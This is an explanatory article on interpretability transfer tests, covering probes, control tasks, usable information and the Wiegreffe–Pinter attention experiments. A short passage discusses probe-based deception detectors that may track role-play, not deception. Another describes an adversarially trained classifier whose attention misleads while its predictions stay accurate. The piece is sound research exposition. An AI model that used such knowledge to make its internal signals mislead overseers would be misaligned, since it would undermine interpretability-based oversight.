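# Testing a model's internal signals by transferring them to other systems

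## Internal signals and the idea of moving them

In a transfer test, researchers take something a neural network computes on the way to its answer, give it to a different system, and measure whether that system then performs its task better. What they take is called an internal signal, the network it comes from is the donor, and the system that gets it is the receiver. Such tests belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) ran an early transfer test in *Attention is not not Explanation*, giving the attention weights of one text classifier to a simpler classifier that handles each word on its own.

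The numbers inside a network come without labels, so a claim that a pattern in them tracks the mood of a text or an intention to deceive needs evidence. A transfer test is one way to get some.

### Inside a film-review classifier

A network might take in a film review and return a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the reviewer liked the film. The network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, engineers run labelled reviews through the network, and a program repeatedly shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes a rule for a word like "superb", so finding out what the network computes requires studying it after training.

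The network splits the review into words or pieces of words, turns each into a vector (a list of often several hundred or several thousand numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so an activation is the sum of the word's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. These additions can change what the activation represents. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tracked words such as "fail" and "doubt" through the small language model GPT-2. When the word followed a negation, as in "You never fail", the sentiment represented by its activation changed from negative to positive within a few layers.

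Words affect one another through attention. At each position, the network computes a relevance score for every position it can draw on, then converts the scores into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the review is "Superb acting throughout" and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The usual conversion raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds the results. A transformer layer does this several times in parallel, with a separate set of weights each time. Because each set has one weight per word, the text can easily be printed as a heat map, with the heavily weighted words shaded. *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), reproduces one hotel review shaded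 three times, for questions about location, cleanliness and service.

Activations are harder to display, because a single number in them seldom means anything on its own. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes an exception, a network trained to generate reviews in which one number, with one cut-off, sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. More often, a property corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, one multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. With an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If the reading is high for reviews by people who liked the film and low for the others, the direction is a candidate for a feature called "positive opinion".

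How far features can be treated as directions is an open question. Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction with five methods and got similar results from all of them. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats features-as-directions as an approximation that works in some settings, and lists concepts that networks represent in curved or otherwise non-linear form. It also reserves the word "feature" for structures that influence what the model does, whereas much of the literature uses it for any direction that tracks something.

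A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe computes **w**·**h** + *b*, where **h** is the activation, **w** is a direction learned from labelled examples and *b* is a constant. Researchers often evaluate probes and other detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

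A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change what the model does. For sentiment, the simplest way to find one is to average the activations for positive reviews and subtract the average for negative reviews. Adding the direction **v** changes an activation **h** to **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of an enthusiastic review and subtracted increasing multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more hostile but stayed mostly coherent.

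A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features without labels. It is a second, smaller model that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping most of the weights at zero. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a direction is active and proposes a name for it, such as "praise for the acting".

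### How inspection misleads

All of these tools can be applied to a single model, and most interpretability work uses them that way. But a good result can come from the tool rather than the model.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that a part-of-speech probe can score well even on tags that the language model doesn't encode. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, then trained probes to predict these tags from a language model's activations. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. The language model could not have encoded the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up for the experiment. The probe had recovered each word's identity from its activation and memorised the matching tag. A linear probe scored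 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so it still memorised a lot, but its success on the real tags is much better evidence of what the activations encode. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

Researchers still take this precaution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore train control probes on labels that depend on position alone and report how much better the real probes perform.

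Heat maps have a different weakness, which is that people usually judge them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that shade an image's pixels by their supposed importance to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Some methods, including plain gradients, gave clearly different maps. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, still outlined the bird in the picture after all the network's learned parameters had been replaced, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. The same could happen with the film reviews. A map that shades "superb" looks right because a reader would have picked that word too, but a method that shades every unusual adjective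 would produce the same map for any network.

### The parts of a transfer test

Transferring the signal to another system lets researchers judge it by a measured score instead of by eye. The problem with probes remains, because a receiver that trains on the signal can also learn the task on its own. (A probe is in effect a very small receiver.) The control therefore matters as much as the signal. The table shows two versions of the test, one with the review classifier and one with language models that write reviews.

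| Part | Attention weights as a guide | A steering direction in a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | A classifier that processes each review as a whole | Language model A |
| Signal | One attention weight per word | The direction from negative to positive opinion |
| Map | None needed, as both systems process the same words | A matrix from A's activations to B's |
| Receiver | A simple network that scores words separately and averages the scores by the weights | Language model B |
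| Control signal | Equal weights for all words | A random direction of the same length |
| Score | Accuracy on new reviews | Share of B's reviews that come out positive |

The test measures how much the donor's signal changes the receiver's accuracy compared with a control. If the simple network classifies 84% of new reviews correctly with equal weights and 88% with the donor's weights, the signal has improved its accuracy by four percentage points. That result applies only to that receiver, those reviews and that control. Other controls can test what the improvement depends on. Shuffling the weights between reviews tests whether the signal has to be matched to the right text, and using weights from an untrained copy of the donor tests whether the improvement depends on anything the donor learned.

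A map is necessary when the two systems have different internal coordinates. Two language models may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Researchers keep maps this simple, as they do with probes, because a map with enough capacity could do the computation that the receiver is supposed to do.

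Stitching and distillation fit the same form. In stitching, researchers use a small trained map to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, and the late layers are the receiver. In distillation, they train a new model (the student) on the outputs or internal signals of an existing one (the teacher). The teacher is the donor and the student is the receiver, which has to work without the teacher once training ends.

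### Five claims

A receiver that improves is a fact about the receiver. People draw at least five conclusions from it about the signal, and they need different evidence:

1. The information is present in the signal.
2. Another system can use it.
3. The donor itself uses it.
4. Other models share it.
5. It means what its label says.

Presence is the weakest. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They point out that on the most permissive view, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, as a person's heart rate represents excitement. By that standard, the plain text of a review already contains everything about the reviewer's opinion that the classifier could extract from it.

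The classifier puts the information into a better format. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, although the brain can read it off only after much further processing. The film reviews can also show how information can be present but not usable. Suppose the donor stores opinion in two numbers, which have the same sign when the reviewer liked the film and opposite signs otherwise. The two numbers fully determine the opinion, so a receiver that can multiply them will sort every review correctly. A receiver that can only take a weighted sum and apply a cut-off will get some reviews wrong, whatever weights it learns. Whether information is usable therefore depends on the kind of receiver, and the formal definition of usable information takes this into account.

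Whether the donor uses the information is a separate question. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' activations about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training. A review classifier's activations may likewise encode the tense of every verb even if the classifier makes no use of it, and a second system that sorts sentences by tense would still benefit from those activations.

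A transfer test leaves the donor model unchanged, so it cannot show on its own which signals the donor uses. Finding that out requires interfering with the donor. When Tigges and colleagues removed the part of each activation that lay along the sentiment direction, a language model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, which is good evidence that it used that direction. If accuracy had not dropped, the result would have been harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may hold a second copy of the information somewhere else.

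The fourth claim is a form of universality, the idea that separately trained models learn the same features. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models arrive at similar procedures, from a strong one, in which their internal representations also converge, and they find more support for the weak one. A receiver's improvement may not be evidence for either version. The word-by-word network in the table, for example, gains from the donor's weights because it has no attention of its own and no way to compute which words matter in context.

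A signal's label can be wrong even when every other claim about the signal is true. In the IMDb collection of film reviews, a standard training set, genre predicts opinion. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports a classifier that was right on 79.3% of the original reviews but on 55.7% of versions that people had edited to reverse the opinion. If researchers named a direction "positive opinion" when it actually separated romances from horror films, the donor could still rely on it, and a second classifier trained on the same collection could use the information it carries. Other models trained on those reviews would probably have the direction too. An enthusiastic review of a horror film would expose the mistake, but only if researchers thought to include one in the test. Milder cases are common. *UNMASK* (2026) presents the leading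 features of a film-review classifier as lists of words, and one feature labelled "negative" responds to phrases such as "not enough", "too much" and "less than", which also appear in many positive reviews.

Philosophers connect this to the possibility of error. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, on the ground that it adds nothing to a test for whether something is a representation. The third condition matters in practice for a deception detector. If the detector's signal represents deception, a high score on a truthful answer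 is a false alarm, which a better threshold might fix. But if the signal tracks role-play, the detector has measured role-play correctly and is mislabeled as a deception detector.

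## Usable information and what a transfer test measures

How much a signal helps a receiver depends on what the receiver can compute. Classical information theory ignores limits on computation, so its measures poorly describe what a transfer test finds. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a version that accounts for these limits.

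Both versions start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy H(Y) is the average of −log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

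These definitions assume an observer who knows all the true probabilities and can carry out any computation. Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA, a common cipher, to show why this assumption is a problem. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does. But a real reader can learn the topic only from the plain text.

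### The definition

Usable information replaces the ideal observer with a stated set of predictors, the predictive family V. Each predictor f in the family takes a signal z and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The uncertainty that the family cannot remove is

H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[z](y)]

Here f[z](y) is the probability that the predictor gave to the value that turned out to be correct. Its negative logarithm is the prediction loss, which is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and larger still for smaller probabilities. E is the average over all cases, and inf (the infimum) is the lowest average that predictors in the family can reach or get arbitrarily close to. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity without the signal, when a predictor has to make the same forecast every time. Usable information is the drop in loss that the signal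 allows:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Usable information is zero when Z and Y are independent, and it is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the signal. The arrow shows direction, which matters because some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. The input of such a function can have far more usable information about the output than the output has about the input.

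The conditional form measures what a signal adds for a predictor that already has something else, B:

I_V(Z→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z)

In a transfer test, B is whatever the receiver has without the donor, such as the text of a film review. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) estimate the signal's usable information conditional on B by training two probes. One gets B and the signal, and the other gets B and a vector of zeros. The estimate is the difference between the probes' losses on new data. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that the loss gap in stitching is itself a conditional usable information.

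Most transfer tests report accuracy, which is coarser than loss. Suppose that on every review, a receiver gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 without the signal and 0.9 with it. Its accuracy is 100% both times, but its loss falls from 0.74 to 0.15 bits.

### An example with two coins

Suppose two fair coin flips, a and b, are each recorded as 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The two flips together determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is also 1 bit.

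Now let V be the family of linear logistic predictors, which compute w₁a + w₂b + c and convert the result to a probability between 0 and 1. When w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, the predictor forecasts 0.5 every time and its loss is 1 bit. Changing w₁ affects only the two cases where a = 1. Y is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so a small change from zero lowers the loss on one about as much as it raises it on the other. The same holds for w₂ and c, and because the loss is convex, no other values give a lower loss. The best loss with the flips is therefore 1 bit, the same as without them, and the usable information is 0.

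If a donor computes the exclusive-or and passes it on as a single number, a linear predictor can use it directly. A weight of 10 and a constant of −5 give the correct answer a probability of 0.993, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

| Signal | Mutual information with Y | Usable by linear logistic predictors | Usable if predictors can also multiply inputs |
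|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both flips | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The computed exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The receiver in the last column can use the term a × b, so it can compute the exclusive-or as a + b − 2ab. If a receiver already has both flips, the donor's signal adds a full bit of usable information when the receiver is linear, but none when it can multiply.

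### Where a gain comes from

The donor in this example has no source of information other than the two flips. Most donors are likewise limited to their input, because a trained network usually computes its activations deterministically. The signal Z is then a function of the input X, so it cannot have more mutual information with Y than X has. This result is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Z also adds no information about Y once X is known.

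Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to BERT, a language model often probed at the time. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one can recover a sentence from its activations. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues doubted that looking for grammar in activations made sense if the goal was to measure mutual information, and called for a precise account of how easily information can be extracted. Hewitt and colleagues treat usable information as such an account, because a network can increase it through computation.

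A receiver's gain may come from the donor's computation, but it may also come from knowledge that the donor acquired in training and the receiver lacks. Suppose the reviews are in Finnish and the receiver has seen only a handful of them. Unlimited computing power would not tell it which Finnish words express praise. A donor trained on a lot of Finnish text has that knowledge in its parameters, and its activations reflect it. Mutual information cannot measure this contribution, because it assumes an observer who already knows how words and opinions are related.

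*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) drops that assumption. Its observer starts with prior beliefs, updates them on a limited set of examples and is then scored on its predictions. For such an observer, examples add information, processing a signal can help, and a signal can make predictions worse. With very few examples, the observer predicted grammatical labels worse from BERT's activations than from the labels' frequencies alone. With unlimited examples, the measure converges to usable information. The size of a gain thus depends on how much training data the receiver has. If a gain disappears as the receiver gets more data, that suggests the donor supplied only what the receiver could have learned from the extra data.

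Computation and learning can be hard to tell apart. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, and the game rules and training algorithm are short, so almost everything in its parameters is the stored result of earlier computation.

Either way, a gain shows that the donor did useful work on the input. It does not show that the donor had new information about the world. If a review leaves out what the reviewer thought of the ending, no activation computed from that review can supply it. (The argument doesn't cover donors that see inputs the receiver lacks, or questions about the donor itself, on which its activations may hold privileged information.)

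### From a better receiver to an informative signal

Researchers usually go from "the receiver improved" to "the signal is informative" in one step. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The receiver does better with the signal than with a control.
2. The control matches the signal in size and format, and the receiver got the same training with both.
3. The map between the two systems did not learn the task itself.
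4. The receiver could not already get the answer from what it had.

If all four premises hold, the signal carries information about the target that this kind of receiver can use and did not already have. The experiment measures the improvement directly, and repeating it with different random seeds shows how reliable that measurement is. The other premises need their own experiments.

### Matching the control

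Each common control tests a different explanation for the gain:

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Zeros or equal weights replace the signal | The receiver does as well alone |
| Noise | Random numbers of the same size and spread replace the signal | Having extra inputs is enough |
| Shuffling | The receiver gets the signal for a different input | The signals help only through something they all share |
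| Untrained donor | The signal comes from a copy with random parameters | The donor's design is enough, without training |
| Simple summary | Word counts or basic word vectors replace the signal | A trivial computation is enough |
| Random labels | The signal stays and the labels become meaningless | The map or receiver is memorising |

Relying on a single control can mislead. Noise may confuse a receiver that has few training examples, so a signal can beat noise and still be no better than sending no signal. Shuffling matters most when the receiver is a capable language model, because any signal from a set of film reviews might reveal that the task is about opinions, and the receiver could improve for that reason alone.

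The untrained donor often performs surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang took ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers for processing context, kept its trained word vectors, and replaced the two layers with an untrained network. A linear probe on the untrained network identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, so training the context layers added less than one percentage point. Training helped much more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where the untrained network scored 79.9% and the first layer 89.7%.

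Equal training includes trying the same number of settings for the real signal and the control. If researchers try many settings with the real signal and only one with the control, they will find a gain even when the two are equally good. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, for both BERT and the baselines, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

### Keeping the map from learning the task

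A trained map, like a probe, can learn the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give each word a random label, measure how easily this happens. They built one for parts of speech and another for grammatical dependencies. In the second, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real dependencies and 93.0% on the randomly assigned rules.

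Control tasks can also guide the design of a probe. Cutting the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, didn't reliably improve selectivity. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, at 26.0 points compared with 31.4. Probes on the first layer may have been more accurate because word identity is easier to read from it.

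The random labels have to be designed to detect the shortcut that researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used position-only labels in one control. In another, it shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. A probe that had learned only about position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

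Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves a great deal of it. They also point out that the control task is unlike language because it gives each word one fixed tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. They think researchers should use the most accurate probe available, since it gives the best estimate of mutual information. But by their own argument, the mutual information is the same as the sentence's, so no probe is needed to find it. A restricted probe instead tests whether the information is in a form that a simple system can use, and researchers should report the restriction as part of the result.

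Control tasks work less well when the probe is a pretrained model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses a language model with a trained prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. A capable receiver may be good at learning arbitrary labels, so a high control score does not show that it ignored the signal on the real task.

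Another approach is to penalise a probe for its size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit both the labels and the probe that predicts them. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses a related argument to limit how much a small map could have learned on its own. For example, a map with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 160,000 bits. If it had to memorise a million random yes-or-no labels, it would have 0.16 bits per label, enough for an accuracy of about 73%. This limit applies only to labels with no pattern. A map needs very few parameters to learn that "superb" means a good review, so a small parameter count rules out memorisation but doesn't rule out learning a simple rule.

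Large non-linear maps can produce almost any result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method for testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap one variable's value between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The task was to work out which of two named people receives something. With a powerful enough map, language models with random parameters matched the algorithm 100% of the time, although they could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. That favours linear maps, but they will miss anything the donor stores in another form.

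### What the receiver already has

A probe that reads a property from activations with 95% accuracy seems impressive until a word count does the same. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares published probe results with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

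(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This correction can make the same model look very different. Garg probed a model of gene activity in single cells for a measure of how precisely its data determined each gene's activity. The probe explained 81% of the variance in one dataset and 57% in another. But simple features already explained 60% in the first dataset and 13% in the second, so the probe recovered 57% and 52% of the respective gaps.

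Garg also re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that counted short sequences in the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal these traits, so the results do not show whether the model represents them. Probes for whether a statement is true did much better than the text classifier on a transfer test. When Garg trained the classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, no better than guessing. The published probes scored 97% on the same test.

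Comparing a signal with a baseline can miss information that the signal would add to the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone leaves it ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on these activations would do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, but a probe on both would beat either one. The two methods also gave different results when they compared ELMo's layers. Usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first context layer to 0.16 in the second when measured as an advantage over the word vectors, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured as an addition to them. Much of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied.

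### Failed transfers

If a receiver does not improve, the signal may still contain the information. The two flips determine their exclusive-or, but a linear receiver given both predicts it no better than chance. A model trained on the board game Othello showed a similar effect. Garg reports that a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74% accuracy, below the 80% achievable by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring whether it was later turned over. When researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or empty, relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so a linear probe could read one labelling accurately but not the other.

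Training a probe can fail too. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a word vector that ignores context, but Pimentel and colleagues found a positive gain from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In English, the remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with the word vectors, but in Turkish it was 0.36 with BERT and 0.23 with the word vectors, an apparent loss of 0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, so Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to probes that had too little training data.

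A transfer test can give a poor result even when the signal still works, because a receiver that already answers correctly has no room to improve, and new test data may contain less information than the old. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then changed the mix of studies. The most variance that any method could explain (the ceiling) fell from 82% to 47%, and the variance that a probe could explain fell from 64% to 40%. The probe's share of the gap between floor and ceiling, however, rose from 78% to 82%.

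A failure is therefore evidence only about one combination of receiver, map and training set. That evidence can be strong when the family of predictors is simple and there is plenty of data, because Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information are then close to the true value. Researchers can also run a positive control by adding a known signal to the donor's activations, in the format they suspect, and checking whether the receiver detects it. If it does, its failure on the real activations is stronger evidence that those activations contain nothing in that format.

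## Attention weights as guides for another model

In 2019, many papers on text classifiers presented attention heat maps as explanations of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that such maps usually explain very little. Wiegreffe and Pinter disagreed, and their reply included a transfer test.

### The dispute

Both teams mainly studied classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that was common before transformers. The LSTM processes a text one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards, carrying information from earlier steps to later ones. It produces one activation per word, and the classifier bases its prediction on a single attention-weighted average of these activations.

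Jain and Wallace changed the weights but not the activations. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", and the output was 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output. Even shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They repeated the search on other texts, looking for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found very different weights. The clearest exception was hospital summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably settle the diagnosis and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

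Jain and Wallace reasoned that if two very different heat maps lead to the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it. They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. On the IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.37 for an LSTM, where 1 is perfect agreement, and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately. They suspected that the LSTM caused the difference because its activation at one word can contain information about every other word, so a heavy weight on "was" could reflect information about the rest of the review.

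Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found them separately for each text, after disconnecting the attention layer's output from the parameters that normally compute it. An IMDb review has 179 words on average and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly lead to the same result. A second explanation also does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On two collections of news articles, an LSTM with equal weights scored within 0.01 of one with learned weights, so they dropped those datasets from the later experiments.

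### A receiver without context

The transfer test has five steps:

1. Train an LSTM with attention to classify texts. This is the donor.
2. Run it on every text and save the attention weights.
3. Build a receiver that has no LSTM and applies the same small layer to each word separately.
4. Train the receiver on the labels, using the donor's saved weights to average its results for the words.
5. Test it on new texts, again with the donor's weights.

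The receiver's prediction depends on the sum

Σ α_t tanh(W**x**_t + **b**)

where **x**_t is the vector for word t, α_t is the donor's weight for that word, and W and **b** are parameters that the receiver learns. The only part that can depend on context is α_t. If the donor's weights were arbitrary, they should be no more useful than equal weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter used four tasks. In Diabetes and Anemia, the model reads hospital discharge summaries to detect a diabetes diagnosis or to tell chronic anemia (the positive class) from acute. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). The adversarial LSTM in the table is a second donor, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make the usual predictions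 with unusual attention.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Receiver with weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Receiver with the ordinary LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Receiver with the adversarial LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Ordinary LSTM itself | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
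| Adversarial LSTM itself | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

In every task, the ordinary LSTM's weights were better than those the receiver learned, which were better than equal weights. The gain was largest on Diabetes. Those summaries average 1,858 words, so the few relevant words barely affect an equally weighted mean. The receiver's learned weights solved most of that problem, but the receiver had to compute each one from the word alone. The LSTM could also use the surrounding text, which may be why its weights added another 0.054.

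On SST, the LSTM's weights beat the self-learned ones by only 0.007. If that were a difference in accuracy, it would amount to about a dozen of the 1,725 test sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter report one score per setting and no spread across random seeds, so the SST result is weak evidence. They considered the dataset borderline because the LSTM lost only 0.009 when they forced it to use equal weights. SST sentences average 19 words, which leaves attention little to filter out.

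### An accurate model with misleading attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversarial LSTM to answer Jain and Wallace's challenge properly, with one model that produces alternative weights for every text. Its training minimises

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where both differences are measured against the ordinary LSTM. A larger λ pushes the attention further away at the cost of less similar predictions. The weights in the table come from models with λ = 0.001.

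On IMDb the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905, slightly above the ordinary LSTM. But a receiver guided by its attention scored 0.700, far below the 0.863 for a receiver with equal weights. Calling every review positive would have scored 0.665. On SST the guided receiver scored 0.592, below the 0.666 for calling everything positive.

A signal can do this much damage because the receiver, unlike the predictors that define usable information, cannot ignore it. The weights control how much of each word reaches the output, so when most of the weight falls on words like "was", the receiver loses nearly everything else in the review.

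Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention captures something about which words are useful that adversarial attention misses. This is a reasonable conclusion about words, but it doesn't imply that the adversarial LSTM works badly. The LSTM could carry the evidence from "waste" to the position of "was", put its weight there and still classify the review correctly. The receiver gets the same weight but can apply it only to the word "was".

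Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found evidence that fits this account. They ranked the activations in each text by attention weight and estimated how much information the activations at each rank carried about the model's output. In LSTMs with the kind of attention that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, activations with higher weights tended to be more informative. This was also true of adversarially trained attention. But when weights were nearly equal, their order was a poor guide to which activation was more informative.

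The failed transfer also doesn't show whether the adversarial LSTM relies on its own attention weights. The LSTM may have copied the evidence to every position, in which case almost any weights would give the same prediction, or it may have stored the evidence only at the positions it weights heavily, in which case the prediction depends on those weights. The receiver would fail in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to shuffle the adversarial model's attention weights and see whether its predictions change, as Jain and Wallace did with ordinary models.

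The exception is Anemia, where the adversarial weights were as good a guide as the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of the summaries are positive, and that positive summaries in such collections tend to contain a few telling words that an adversary can't easily avoid. The adversarial attention was in fact closer to the original than in the other tasks. The high scores also have a high baseline, since answering "positive" every time gives an F1 of 0.777. On Diabetes, the adversarial weights were worse than self-learned ones but better than equal weights, and the adversarial LSTM was itself less accurate than the ordinary one.

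### Passing on a verdict

A transfer may succeed because the donor's weights pick out the words that matter, but the weights could also carry the donor's own prediction to the receiver. This is possible because an LSTM computes its attention weights from activations that can already reflect the whole text.

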